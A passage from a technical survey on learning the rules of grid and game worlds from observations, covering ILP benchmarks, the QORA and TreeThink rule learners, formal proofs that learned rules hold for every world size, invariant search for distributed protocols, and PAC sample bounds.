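| ASPAL | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Metagol | 34% | 6% | 60% |
| ILASP* | 40% | 18% | 88% |

The best system, ILASP*, learned a perfect next-state program for only 18% of the games. A method that copied similar states scored within two points of ILASP* in balanced accuracy but never produced a perfect program. "Perfect" here refers only to results on the test data, and some perfect scores were trivial because 4% of the test cases had no positive examples in either the training or the test data, so an empty program was enough.

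Most failures were timeouts. When ILASP* finished within its 30-minute limit, its program was usually perfect. One exception was the game Untwisty Corridor, where no playthrough in the training data reached the end. ILASP* returned an empty program, which implies that the game never ends. This program fit the training data and was as short as possible, but it was wrong on the test data.

The searches took so long because many of the true programs are large. The reference program for when a player wins Connect Four has 14 clauses and 72 literals, and it would need more than 400 literals if it did not define helper concepts such as "row", "diagonal" and "line". The benchmark did not supply these concepts. Metagol could invent helper predicates but struggled with programs of more than eight clauses.

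Popper, a later system, can now assemble a larger program from parts instead of having to generate it whole. *Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* (2025) describes the extra stage that does this. It saves small programs that entail some of the positive examples and none of the negative ones, then searches for a combination of them that covers all the positive examples. In the *CRAFT* experiments, Popper averaged one second per learning call over 29,045 calls, though with a restricted set of predicates and on much smaller problems than a whole board game.

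Language models that write code world models have less trouble producing large programs, because large programs with helper functions are common in ordinary code. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, the programs predicted transitions very accurately in most of the card and board games tested. The exception was gin rummy, where accuracy on test data was 79% because the model did not capture the game's multi-stage scoring from a few recorded games. But these models were given each game's written rules, which the systems in the 2019 benchmark did not have, so their success does not show that they could recover the same rules from recorded play alone.

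### One small rule for each kind of change

QORA, which Stella and Loguinov published in 2024, learns a separate rule for each combination of object class, attribute and action instead of searching for one large program. The grid world with walls and a player has two classes, one attribute (position) and five actions, including staying put. That makes ten rules, six of which always predict no change. The version with coloured doors has 30 rules.

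Each rule predicts the change in an attribute rather than its new value. For the player's position under the action "right", the possible outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 0). The same two outputs work in column 500, whereas a rule that predicted positions directly would need an output for every column. To predict a whole state, QORA goes through the objects one at a time, looks up the rule for each attribute and adds the predicted change, so an extra wall needs one more lookup but no new rule.

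QORA builds the conditions of these rules from two kinds of test, which it generates from the states it observes:

- An attribute-equality test checks whether an object's attribute has a particular value, such as colour = 1.
- A relative-difference test checks whether two objects' values differ by a particular amount, such as position of W minus position of P = (1, 0).

Stella and Loguinov count almost 300 such basic facts in an 8 by 8 world with walls. Nobody tells the program that only adjacent walls affect the player's movement, so at the start it cannot rule out that a wall in the far corner does too. This vocabulary also allows position-specific rules. QORA cannot test for "column 6" in one step because positions are pairs of numbers, but it could list the six interior positions in that column of an 8 by 8 world.

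A rule must also work for any number of walls. QORA applies the test "one cell to the right of P" to every wall and records only which results occurred: true, false, both or neither. "There exists" holds if "true" occurred, and "for all" holds if "false" did not. This test therefore needs a table with only four entries, whether there are sixteen walls or five thousand. For each entry, QORA counts how often each change followed. The size of the table depends on the number of tests in the condition, not on the number of objects.

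### Scoring a test

To choose among hundreds of tests, QORA gives each one a score, S. Let x be the result of a test and y the change that followed. From its counts, QORA estimates P(x, y), the share of observations with that combination, and P(y|x), the share of observations with result x in which y followed. Then

```
S = sum over all x and y of  P(y|x) · P(x, y)
```

S is the average probability that the rule assigns to what happened. It equals 1 when each test result always goes with the same change.

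Suppose the record contains 100 attempts to move right in 8 by 8 worlds, and walls blocked 30 of them. Without any test, the best estimate is a 70% chance of moving and a 30% chance of staying, so the baseline is S = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The table compares this baseline with three tests, using invented counts.

| Test | If true | If false | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 70 moved, 30 stayed | 0.58 |
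| An unrelated fact, true half the time | 34 moved, 16 stayed | 36 moved, 14 stayed | 0.581 |
| The player is at (6, 2) | 0 moved, 5 stayed | 70 moved, 25 stayed | 0.63 |
| A wall is at offset (1, 0) from the player | 0 moved, 30 stayed | 70 moved, 0 stayed | 1 |

The unrelated fact scores slightly above the baseline because its two groups differ by chance. Dividing the same observations into groups can never lower S and nearly always raises it a little, so a learner that accepted every increase would fill its rules with irrelevant conditions.

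QORA therefore calculates a confidence interval for each score and accepts a test only when its interval lies above the baseline. The user sets the confidence level, 1 − α, and α is usually 0.01. A smaller α makes the intervals wider, so QORA needs more observations but accepts fewer irrelevant tests by chance. However, α applies to one comparison at a time. QORA compares hundreds of tests repeatedly as data arrive, so the chance that it ever accepts an irrelevant one can be much higher than α.

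The position test, by contrast, has a real advantage in 8 by 8 worlds. A player at (6, 2) there always has the border wall on the right, so the test would pass with enough data. It stays out of the final rule because the wall test already scores 1, and adding the position test cannot improve that score. As with Popper, a preference for using no more conditions than necessary excludes the size-specific rule, which the 8 by 8 observations alone do not rule out.

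QORA builds rules with several conditions step by step. When a new test becomes the highest-scoring one, QORA combines it with the other accepted tests and scores the combinations. In a world with doors, suppose walls block 30 of 100 moves and the player faces a door in another 10, five of them with a door of the wrong colour. The baseline is 0.545. The wall test raises S to 0.91, adding "is there a door?" raises it to 0.95, and comparing the colours raises it to 1. On its own, the door test would score only 0.55, barely above the baseline. QORA makes such tests easier to find by skipping observations that its best rule already predicts, so that the remaining tests are compared on how well they explain that rule's mistakes.

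### Rules that connect several objects

QORA has trouble predicting scores and rewards. In Stella and Loguinov's maze world, each action subtracts one point from the score, walking into a wall subtracts two, and reaching a goal adds one. The score is an attribute of a special "game" object, which has no position. To predict how the score changes under "right", a rule must test whether there is a player with a wall next to it. That test requires one "there exists" inside another, which QORA cannot express because its conditions relate the object being predicted to only one other object at a time. QORA did not reach zero error in any world with rewards.

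Stella and Loguinov (2026) name this as one of two apparent causes of QORA's failures. The other is that QORA does not track which object passed an earlier test, which makes it hard to learn rules with several conditions on the same object. Both problems also affect complicated rules unrelated to rewards. In a world with keys and locked doors, QORA did not learn the exact rules even after the researchers removed the score.

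Their newer program, TreeThink, keeps the division into small rules but writes each one as a first-order logical decision tree, a form that Hendrik Blockeel and Luc De Raedt introduced in 1998. Each branch asks a yes-or-no question about the state, and each leaf gives a change. The tree for moving right in the world with keys is equivalent to this program, where P is the player:

```
if some wall W has pos(W) - pos(P) = (1, 0):        (0, 0)
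else if some door D has pos(D) - pos(P) = (1, 0):
        if open(D) = 1:                             (1, 0)
        else if some key K has held(K) = 1:         (1, 0)
        else:                                       (0, 0)
else:                                               (1, 0)
```

When the door test succeeds, TreeThink binds the variable D to the door that passed, and the next test checks that same door. Without binding, "there is a door to the right" and "there is an open door" could be true of two different doors, and the rule would move the player through a locked one. If several objects pass a test, TreeThink keeps them all as possible bindings, and a later test succeeds if any of them passes it. If no object passes, the variable stays unbound in that branch of the tree.

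The score rule in the maze now has two conditions. If some player has a wall one cell to the right, the score changes by −2. Otherwise, it changes by +1 if some player has a goal there and by −1 if not.

### Growing and revising a tree

A TreeThink rule starts as a single leaf that predicts the changes seen so far in their observed proportions. Each new observation enters at the root, where the program updates the counts for every candidate test, including tests on objects already bound higher in the tree and tests that introduce new objects. When a test's confidence interval for S lies entirely above the baseline's, the leaf becomes a branch with two new leaves. The observation then passes down the side that matches its test result, and the process repeats there.

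Early data can mislead this process. If the first few dozen moves include many from (6, 2), the position test might be the first to clear the baseline and end up at the root. TreeThink therefore keeps scoring the alternatives at every branch. It switches to the wall test only once that test's interval lies entirely above the interval of the test in use, because switching means discarding everything below that branch and learning it again. In two of their worlds, Stella and Loguinov found that learning was faster and more stable with this design than with trees whose branches were fixed once made.

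TreeThink stops growing a branch when no test beats its baseline. In a deterministic world, a leaf whose observations all show the same change already has S = 1, so no test can improve it. The tree then contains only the tests needed to sort the data.

### Moving the rules to larger worlds

Stella and Loguinov trained QORA on 1,000 observations of randomly chosen moves in 8 by 8 worlds with walls and a player. They then stopped learning and tested the rules in worlds of 64 by 64 and 128 by 128 cells, the larger of which contained almost 5,000 objects. QORA made no errors in any run. Rules tied to positions in an 8 by 8 world would have failed in these larger worlds, so the result is good evidence that QORA had found the adjacent-wall condition. The neural networks in the same study had not learned it.

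The TreeThink researchers repeated each experiment ten times. They tested the move from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32 levels in three worlds with rewards: the maze, a version with coins to collect, and the world with keys. TreeThink's error fell to zero in all three. The maze needed fewer than 2,000 observations, while the experiments with keys ran to two million. Stella and Loguinov suggest that keys are hard because some of the rules rarely matter, such as the rule that a player already holding a key can't step onto another.

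The number of observations needed to learn the rules depends mainly on how many different rules there are and how often the relevant cases appear in the data. In a series of worlds with up to eight kinds of player and eight copies of each movement action, the number of observations before TreeThink's last error grew in proportion to the number of actions. The program learns each action's rules separately, even when they are identical.

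Some experiments are set up so that the relevant cases appear. In QORA's hardest test world, players can jump over a gate if the far side is clear. The levels usually start the player near a gate, because random play would otherwise almost never produce a useful jump. QORA learned that world perfectly within 500,000 observations, but if players had usually started farther from the gates, the same number of observations might have contained too few jumps to learn from.

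Popper's theorems have no counterpart for QORA or TreeThink. Popper searches a finite space exhaustively, so it will find a program that fits if the space contains one. QORA and TreeThink build conditions one test at a time and keep a test only if it improves prediction. Suppose a gate opens when either a lever is up or a lamp is lit, but not both, and each is true half the time, independently of the other. The gate then opens half the time whether the lever is up or down, and whether the lamp is lit or unlit. Either test alone leaves S at the baseline of 0.5, although the two together would raise it to 1. A tree that splits only when a single test beats the baseline would therefore never split, except by chance, even though a correct tree needs only two levels of tests.

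TreeThink does not seem to have had this problem in any of Stella and Loguinov's test worlds. It reached zero error in every world without randomness for which they report a result. They do not give a theory of when the program converges on the right rules or how many observations it needs, and leave that to future work.

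## How can a learned rule be proved correct for every object count and world size?

TreeThink's error fell to zero in worlds of up to 32 by 32 cells, but that is still the result of a finite test. In a benchmark, however, someone programmed the true rules and can state them. It is then possible to compare the learned rule with the true one and prove that they give the same answer in every valid state. (Proofs about a world whose rules nobody knows have to start from other premises.)

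### The wall rule

Under the true rule T, the action "right" moves the player P one cell to the right unless a wall occupies that cell, and walls never move. The learned model M predicts a change of (0, 0) in the player's position if some wall W has pos(W) − pos(P) = (1, 0), and a change of (1, 0) otherwise. It predicts no change for walls.

Stella and Loguinov give both rules but do not write out the proof that the rules agree, which takes only a few lines. In any valid state, with any number of walls and a grid of any size, let p be the player's position and q = p + (1, 0) the next cell.

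- Suppose a wall occupies q. For that wall, pos(W) − pos(P) = q − p = (1, 0), so the test succeeds and M leaves the player at p. T does the same.
- Suppose no wall occupies q. Then every wall has a position other than q, so none has pos(W) − pos(P) = (1, 0). The test fails and M moves the player to q. T does the same.

One of these cases always holds, so M and T agree about the player. They also agree that walls stay where they are, so M(s, right) = T(s, right). No step depends on the size of the grid or on the number of walls, because the second case covers every wall at once. The proofs for the other three directions differ only in the offset.

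The same argument fails for a rival that relies on absolute coordinates. Here is one with 36 clauses, one for each interior cell of an 8 by 8 world:

```
blocked  if  P is at (1, 1) and some wall is at (2, 1)
         or  P is at (1, 2) and some wall is at (2, 2)
         ...
         or  P is at (6, 6) and some wall is at (7, 6)
```

This list agrees with T in all 1.24 trillion valid states of the 8 by 8 world, so it would pass every test there. The proof still works when there is no wall at q, because then no clause is true. When there is a wall at q, the proof needs a clause for the player's cell, and the list has one only if that cell is among the 36. The proof therefore needs the extra premise that the world is no larger than 8 by 8.

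The gap also leads to a counterexample in a 9 by 9 world. A player in column 7 stands next to the border wall, but no clause covers that column, so the rule predicts that the player walks into the wall. The rule also misses walls next to a player in row 7. It is wrong in 10 of every 49 valid states, about 20%.

### What the keys rule takes for granted

The proof for the wall rule needed almost no facts about valid states, but a proof for TreeThink's published rule for moving right in the world with keys needs several. That rule lets a player through a door if the door is open or some key is held.

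Stella and Loguinov describe the true behaviour in words. A locked door blocks a player who arrives without an unused key, each key works only once, and a player who holds a key cannot step onto another unused one. Their paper does not compare this description with the published tree, so the comparison below is new.

By the description, the player stays put in three situations:

- a wall is in the next cell;
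- a locked door is there and the player holds no unused key;
- an unused key is there and the player already holds another.

The tree keeps the player in place if there is a wall, or if there is at least one door, none of the doors there is open, and the player holds no key. This matches the description's wall and door conditions only if valid states satisfy the following facts.

| Fact about valid states | What could go wrong without it |
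|---|---|
| No cell contains both an open door and a locked one | The test "open(D) = 1" succeeds if any door in the cell is open, so the tree moves the player through the locked one |
| Every door is either open or locked | The tree would treat a door with some third status as locked |
| held(K) = 1 exactly when a player carries K and has not used it | A used key could open another door |
| There is only one player | One player could open a door with another player's key |

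The rule that a cell contains at most one door would guarantee the fact in the top row. Given all four facts, the tree's door condition is the same as the description's.

The remaining difference arises when the player holds a key and an unused key lies in the next cell. Under the description, the player stays in place, but the tree has no test for this and predicts a move. This can happen in a valid state, since a player can pick up one key and walk up to another. The published tree is therefore not equivalent to the description unless it also tests for an unused key ahead while another key is held before it predicts a move. TreeThink's error in this world fell to zero, so the tree it learned probably contains such a test and the published one is probably a simplified illustration. But the paper prints learned trees only for the maze and the world with coins.

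The learned trees for coins also rely on an unstated fact, that no coin shares a cell with a wall. To predict the score after the action "down", TreeThink first checks for a coin in the cell below the player. If there is an uncollected one, it predicts a gain of 5 without checking for a wall. The tree that predicts whether a coin gets collected never tests for walls. Ordinary levels have no coins inside walls, so the missing checks cause no errors there, but a proof that the trees are correct would have to include this fact as a premise.

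### From one step to any number of steps

An agreement proved for valid states covers only one step. Extending it to whole plans also requires a proof that every step from a valid state leads to another valid state.

In the grid world, suppose a state is valid and the player takes the action "right". Walls do not move, so they still fill the border. The player either stays on a floor cell or moves to q, and moves only if q has no wall. The cell q cannot lie outside the grid, because the player started on an interior cell and the border surrounds the interior. There is still exactly one player, on one floor cell, so the new state is valid. The other actions work in the same way.

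Suppose the world and the model start in the same valid state and receive the same actions, with the model using each prediction as its next input. The claim is that after any number of steps t, the model's state equals the world's state and is valid.

- At t = 0 this is true by assumption.
- Suppose it is true at t. Both then apply the next action to the same valid state. One-step agreement gives them the same next state, and that state is valid by the argument above. The claim is therefore true at t + 1.

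One-step agreement between the model and the world implies, by induction, agreement at every time t. The error rate per step is exactly zero, so errors do not accumulate over any number of steps. The argument requires one-step agreement for every action and for every attribute of every object, including the score if the world has one. A model with a perfect rule for the player's position but a faulty one for the keys could go wrong after a few steps.

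A condition like "the state is valid" is called an inductive invariant. *Paxos Made EPR* (Padon, Losa and colleagues, 2017) defines this as a condition that holds in every initial state and still holds after any step from a state that satisfies it. If the invariant also implies a desired property, that property holds in every state the system can reach.

A property can be true in every reachable state without being inductive. In the grid world, "the player is inside the grid" is true in every reachable state. It is also true in a state where the border wall has a gap and the player stands beside it, but one step through the gap makes it false. Padon and colleagues call such a step a counterexample to induction. No real level has a gap, but the property alone does not rule one out. Adding "walls fill the border" makes the combination inductive.

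### How a solver does the comparison

A person can write these proofs by hand for a few short rules. For longer ones, a program called an SMT solver can help. It looks for a situation that makes a logical formula true, or proves that there is none. To compare a learned rule with the true one, the user asks it about this formula:

```
s is a valid state,  and  M(s, a) is different from T(s, a)
```

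If the solver finds a valid state where the rules disagree, that state is a counterexample. If it proves that no such state exists, the rules agree in every valid state of every size.

The published keys tree makes a good example. For the player's position, the only questions are which objects lie in the next cell and whether some key is held. If every door is either open or locked, the tree and the description can disagree in just two ways, and both require that no wall is ahead:

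```
∃ d ∃ e ∀ k:   d is a locked door ahead, e is an open door ahead,
               and k is not a held key
∃ j ∃ k:       j is an unused key ahead, and k is a held key
```

In both formulas every "there exists" comes before every "for all". Formulas of this form that contain no function symbols make up the Bernays–Schönfinkel–Ramsey fragment of first-order logic, also known as effectively propositional logic or EPR. They have a very useful property, which *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) states exactly: if such a formula is true in any world at all, it is true in one with no more objects than the formula has constants and existential quantifiers. A constant here is a name for one particular object, such as the player. (*On the Expressive Completeness of Bernays-Schönfinkel-Ramsey Separation Logic* (2018) gives the bound for n existential quantifiers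 as max(1, n), since a world in this logic is never empty.)

Suppose the formula is true in a world with 5,000 objects. We can delete every object except those that the constants name and one to satisfy each "there exists". The "for all" part was true of every object, so it is still true of those that remain.

The formulas for the keys rule have one constant, the player, and two existential quantifiers. So if the tree and the description disagree anywhere, they also disagree in a situation with at most three objects. Checking every arrangement of the player and up to two other objects therefore shows whether they agree in worlds of all sizes. We can add the fact that no cell contains both an open door and a locked one without raising the bound, because it is a "for all" statement. This fact rules out the disagreement about doors, and the solver would then return the other disagreement, in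 which the player holds one key and another key lies ahead. Once the tree includes the missing test, it agrees with the description in all these small situations, and therefore in every world.

### Rules for which the method fails

The bound depends on the order of the quantifiers. Suppose a gate opens when every lamp has a lit switch next to it, a condition of the form "for all lamps there exists a switch". Deleting objects can make this condition false, because a lamp may lose its only lit switch. In the worst case, a formula of this form can be true only in an infinite world. For example, if every cell has another cell to its right, and moving right never leads back to the same cell, the row must be infinite.

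A solver can still decide some formulas with nested quantifiers. Padon and colleagues draw a graph of the types of object in the formula, with an arrow from lamps to switches whenever a "there exists a switch" depends on a "for all lamps". If the arrows form no cycle, the solver can decide the formula, and if the formula has an example, it has a finite one. The gate rule alone creates no cycle, but adding "every switch controls some lamp" would create one. *On Generalizing Decidable Standard Prefix Classes of First-Order Logic* (2017) describes another extension of the fragment that allows some nested quantifiers and keeps a bound on the size of the smallest example.

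First-order logic can't express some rules that involve counting or connectivity. "At least three lamps are lit" is easy to write with three existential quantifiers, but no first-order sentence expresses "more than half of the lamps are lit" for every number of lamps. Similarly, if a lamp lights up when some chain of wires links it to a battery, the rule must cover chains of any length, and no single first-order sentence can do that.

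Engineers often get around such limits by replacing a difficult concept with the few facts about it that a proof needs. Padon and colleagues did this for Paxos, a family of procedures that unreliable computers use to agree on one value. Paxos relies on majorities, and they avoided counting by treating sets of computers as a further kind of object and stating facts about them, such as that any two majorities share a member. They also rewrote parts of the procedure to remove cycles from the graph, and used a program to check that each change was sound.

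No method can work for all first-order rules. In 1950, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether some finite world makes it true. The same limit applies to comparing rules. Suppose one rule is "stay if φ is true, otherwise move", where φ is any first-order sentence, and the other is "always move". The two rules agree in every finite world exactly when no finite world makes φ true. A program that could compare any two rules could therefore decide whether some finite world makes φ true, for every φ, which Trakhtenbrot proved impossible.

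A search for disagreements is still worthwhile. A program can check all worlds of one size, then all worlds of the next, and if two rules differ in some finite world, it will eventually find a difference. If they never differ, the search never ends, and no general procedure is certain to produce a proof instead. The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all sentences, but it does not prevent a proof for a particular pair of rules, like the proof for walls.

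### Positions are numbers

The formulas for the keys rule simplified it by using "ahead". The learned rule instead subtracts one position from another, where each position is a pair of whole numbers.

When formulas combine quantifiers with arithmetic, deciding whether they are true can be unsolvable in general. *The Bernays–Schönfinkel–Ramsey Fragment with Bounded Difference Constraints over the Reals is Decidable* (Voigt, 2017) recalls that this already happens for whole numbers with addition and comparison if the formulas can also use a single property they leave undefined, such as "column x contains a wall". Such formulas can describe the run of a simple computer, so a method for deciding them all would also decide whether any given program halts. Allowing only differences, as in x − y = 1, does not make the problem solvable if the formulas also contain undefined properties like this one.

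Voigt proves that the problem with differences becomes solvable over the real numbers if each variable has a fixed lower and upper limit. In a grid of whole numbers, fixed limits would leave only finitely many cases, but they would also limit the size of the world, and the proof is supposed to cover every size.

The wall and keys rules are easier to handle because each test of position compares an object with the one player, and only the offset (1, 0) matters. The user can replace the subtraction with the property "ahead", as above, without losing anything, because any choice of which objects are ahead corresponds to some real arrangement on a large enough grid.

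The facts about valid states can need more care, because their logical form depends on what the user treats as an object. If walls are objects with positions, "walls fill the border" means that for every border cell there exists a wall in that cell, which puts a "there exists" after a "for all". If cells are the objects and being a wall is a property of a cell, the same fact becomes "every border cell is a wall", which needs only "for all". But the user must then describe how cells fit together without using numbers.

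Padon and colleagues handle numbers by stating axioms, which are basic facts about them. For example, four "for all" statements define what an ordering is. Anything that follows from true axioms is also true, so the proofs hold for actual numbers. The counterexamples are less reliable, because the axioms may leave something out. A solver given only a few axioms about neighbouring cells might return a "grid" in which going up and then right leads to a different cell from going right and then up. The user then has to add an axiom and try again.

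### When a check of small worlds is enough

Parameterised verification is the study of systems whose size can vary, such as networks with any number of computers. One of its aims is to find a cutoff, a size c such that any property that holds at every size up to c also holds at every larger size. Checking a property at every size up to c then proves it for all sizes. For the keys rule, the small-model bound gives a cutoff of three objects.

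A cutoff for world size is also easy to derive in the grid world. Suppose the learned rule for "right" can use only three kinds of test:

- whether the player is in a particular cell;
- whether a particular cell contains a wall;
- whether some wall is one cell to the right of the player.

Let k ≥ 1 be the largest coordinate of any cell the rule names. Then k + 3 is a cutoff, meaning that if the rule agrees with T in all valid worlds up to k + 3 by k + 3, it agrees with T everywhere.

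If the rule and T disagree in some larger world, we can build a world of size k + 3 where they also disagree. We copy every cell whose coordinates are both at most k. If the player is in one of those cells, we leave the player there and also copy the cell to the right of the player. Otherwise, we put the player at (1, k + 1), with a wall to the right if there was one in the larger world. We fill the border with walls and make everything else floor. Every test has the same result as in the larger world, so the rule makes the same prediction. T depends only on the cell to the right of the player, so its output is also the same.

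Coordinates in an 8 by 8 world go up to 7, so a rule of this kind learned there has a cutoff of at most 10. A complete check at 8 by 8 stops two sizes short of that, which is why the list of 36 clauses can pass it and fail at 9 by 9. A rule that names no cells needs checking only in worlds up to 4 by 4. Because the cutoff depends on the form of the rule, somebody has to look at the rule before relying on the cutoff. A 10 by 10 world has about 590 billion billion valid states, too many for a computer to go through one by one, so a complete check would need a solver or an argument by cases.

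There may be no useful cutoff. For example, if a gate opens when the number of lamps is even, a check with one number of lamps cannot establish that a rule holds for all other numbers. *DistAI* (Yao, Tao and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about networks whose behaviour depends on whether the number of computers is odd or even.

### Guessing from small worlds and proving for all

Even without a cutoff, small worlds can suggest what to prove. *On Symmetry and Quantification* (Goel, 2021) describes proving a safety property for every size as finding an inductive invariant with quantifiers that implies the property. Finding the invariant is often the hard part. For distributed protocols, which computers in a network use to coordinate, DistAI automates the search.

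One of its examples is the Ricart–Agrawala protocol, which lets computers take turns using a shared resource. A computer asks all the others for permission and may start once every one of them has replied. The desired property is that no two computers use the resource at the same time. By itself this is not inductive. Imagine that computer A is using the resource while B already has a reply from everyone, including A. The property holds, but B may now start, and then it fails. The protocol never reaches such a state, and two further facts rule it out:

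- No two computers have replies from each other at the same time.
- A computer that is using the resource has a reply from every other one.

If A is using the resource, it has a reply from B, so B cannot also have a reply from A. Together the three statements are inductive, and each has the form "for all computers".

DistAI finds such facts by simulating the protocol on small networks, usually with at most three more computers than the minimum. It records the states that occur and looks for short "for all" statements that are true in all of them, beginning with the strongest. It passes these guesses to IVy, a verification tool that uses a solver to check whether they are inductive at every size. Some guesses fail because the simulations were too small or too few. In a protocol for electing a leader, for instance, one guess might be that no computer is ever the leader. When IVy rejects this,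 DistAI tries weaker versions, such as "no computer is the leader if another has a higher number".

Yao and colleagues prove that if "for all" statements are enough to establish the property, DistAI will find suitable ones in finite time. Otherwise it may run forever. In their tests it succeeded on 13 of 14 protocols, each in less than a minute. *I4*, an earlier system that derives its guesses from one small network at a time, solved nine. DistAI failed on Paxos, which needs an invariant with "there exists", but another system, SWISS, found one automatically.

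The proof covers every size, and its validity does not depend on the simulations, which are only used to find a candidate invariant. The same approach could supply the premises for a learned rule. Sample levels of the coins world would suggest that no coin shares a cell with a wall, and a solver could then confirm that no action changes this. The property would also have to hold in every starting level, which depends on how the game generates its levels.

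Automated methods for finding invariants require the developer to describe the protocol in a restricted logic (Zhang, Hance and colleagues, 2024, *Inductive Invariants That Spark Joy*). A developer who cannot do so has to work out the invariant by hand.

### "Provably correct" for four processes

Some researchers use "provably correct" to mean that something has passed a bounded check. *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (Hui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes GGMS, a system that invents protocols by trial and error, given a definition of a correct outcome but no examples of working protocols. One of its tasks is consensus, in which several processes, each on its own computer, must agree on a value even if some crash while sending messages.

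In GGMS, a neural network proposes what each process should do, guided by a search like those used for the board game Go. A checker then runs the proposal on every combination of starting values and crashes. If any run fails, GGMS trains further on the failures, and it returns a protocol only when every run succeeds. Because the checker covers every case, this proves the protocol correct for the given number of processes. In the largest setting, which had four processes of which up to three could crash, GGMS found a correct consensus protocol in all ten attempts, taking 56 hours on average.

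Hui and colleagues say the guarantee applies only to a fixed number of processes, and they leave proofs for any number to future work. They expect the system might reach eight to ten processes, but probably not 100. A protocol learned for four processes has no defined behaviour for five, because its input has exactly four places for messages. TreeThink's rules, by contrast, can make a prediction in a world of any size, though the prediction may be wrong.

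A person may still be able to generalise what GGMS finds. Its paper prints a protocol for atomic commit, in which everyone has to either commit to a change or abort it. At most one process may crash, and there are two rounds of messages:

- In round 1, a process marks itself "a" if it receives a message from everyone and all of them want to commit. Otherwise it marks itself "b".
- In round 2, it commits if every message it receives is "a". Otherwise it aborts.

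These instructions use "everyone" and "every", so they apply to any number of processes, and a short argument, which the paper does not give, proves that they always work. If no process crashes in round 1, all of them receive the same messages and choose the same mark, so a crash in round 2 cannot cause a disagreement. If one crashes in round 1, the survivors may choose different marks, but no further crash is possible, so in round 2 they all receive the same marks from one another and make the same decision. If any process votes to abort, each of the others either receives that vote or detects that it is missing, so every mark is "b" and everyone aborts. If all vote to commit and no message is lost, everyone commits.

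The exhaustive check had to be run separately for each number of processes. This argument covers every number because it divides the runs by when the crash happens, regardless of how many processes there are.

### Reading a rule, proving it and checking the proof

Stella and Loguinov rely on inspection to check TreeThink's models. Inspection is enough for the wall rule but becomes less reliable as rules grow. A reader could easily miss that the published keys tree lacks a test for a second key. The coins tree is right only if no coin lies in a wall, which a reader may assume without noticing. The notation can also mislead, because two variables in TreeThink's code cannot refer to the same object, so "some key K" means a key other than any the rule has already picked out. The usual ∃ of logic has no such restriction, and in some rules the difference would change the prediction.

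A written proof makes such assumptions easier to find, because its author has to state what each case needs. The facts about doors and keys came up this way. But people make mistakes in proofs, such as overlooking a case, and reviewers can miss them too.

A user can produce a machine-checked proof by writing out the steps in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, or by encoding the question in a decidable fragment of logic such as EPR and letting a solver answer it. Padon and colleagues compared the two approaches for Paxos and found that they needed very similar invariants. The proof assistant could pass parts of the work to automatic provers, but these often failed outside a decidable fragment and an expert then had to intervene, whereas every check within EPR was automatic.

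The machine checks only what the user has encoded. It cannot detect that the formula for T differs from the game, or that the formula for M treats variables differently from TreeThink's code. If the paper describes the keys world inaccurately, a valid proof based on that description will be about a slightly different world. For example, someone would have to check the game's source code to confirm that a player who holds a key cannot step onto another one.

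## When do the observations single out the right rules?

A solver can compare a learned rule with the true one only if someone has written down the true one. A learner in an unfamiliar world has only its observations and its assumptions about what the rules can look like. Observations can fail to single out the right rule, as with Stella and Loguinov's coloured doors, which block a player of a different colour. The player can switch between colours 0 and 1. Suppose every door in the training worlds has colour 0, and compare two rules for what happens at a door.

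| Player's colour | Door's colour | What happens | "Blocked if the colours differ" | "Blocked if the player has colour 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Moves | Right | Right |
| 1 | 0 | Stays | Right | Right |
| 0 | 1 | Stays | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 1 | Moves | Right | Wrong |

Only the first two rows can occur in the training worlds, so both rules stay in the version space (the set of models that fit all the data) however long training lasts.

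This is why QORA made errors when it switched from one-colour worlds to larger ones with both colours. It still made fewer than an untrained program would, because what it had learned about walls applied there too. When it had trained on both colours, the switch to larger worlds caused no additional errors. A single move into a door of colour 1 is enough to refute the second rule, but QORA needed up to 5,000 observations to recover. The likely reasons are that random moves seldom lead into a door and that QORA changes a rule only when its counts clearly favour another.

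### Formulas that fit every training world

A richer language leaves many more rival rules. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) gave language models and solvers problems that each contain several small worlds. In the version that shows every fact, a world has 5 to 12 objects, two properties and two relations, R and S. Some objects are labelled, and the task is to find one first-order formula that picks out exactly the labelled objects in every world. An example is "everything that x is related to by R is itself related to something by S".

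These formulas name no particular object, but they can still memorise the training worlds. A first-order formula can describe any finite world completely, apart from the names of its objects. A long enough formula can therefore contain a separate case for each training world that picks out the right objects there, with no connection between the cases. Language models often produced large formulas that did this in a milder form, splitting the data into cases by accidental features of the training worlds.

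Batzoglou chose the worlds to make it harder for a rival formula to fit them all. While building a problem, the generator tracks about 1,500 rival formulas and accepts a new world only if it rules out at least one rival that fits all the worlds accepted so far. Even so, the worlds may not single out the intended formula.

*Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026), a follow-up paper, measured how often a perfect fit was misleading. It combined language models with a program that repairs and shortens their formulas. Of 64 difficult problems, the best combination, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, matched every training label in 89.1%, but its formula was also right in every held-out world in only 32.8%.

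Every formula no longer than the one that generated the labels was right in all the held-out worlds, but at most 1.7% of those more than 25 elements longer were. Shortening a formula did not reliably help unless it ended up about as long as the generating formula. When two formulas for the same problem were both too long, the shorter one had no clear advantage. A learner in an unfamiliar world does not know the generating formula's length, so it cannot apply this test directly.

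Short formulas deserve more trust because there are few of them, so it is unlikely that any of the wrong ones will fit a lot of data by accident.

### How many observations are enough?

Suppose the hypothesis space H, the set of all models that the learner can return, is finite and contains the true dynamics. The learner receives m observations drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A model that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases fits all m with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such models, so the probability that any of them fits all the data is less than |H|e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

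```
m ≥ (1/ε) · ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) )
```

With that many observations, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every consistent model has an error rate of at most ε, so the learner can return any of them. This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, in the framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The bound includes the ln|H| term because the learner chooses the model after seeing the data, whereas the bound for a model fixed before testing has only the ln(1/δ) term.

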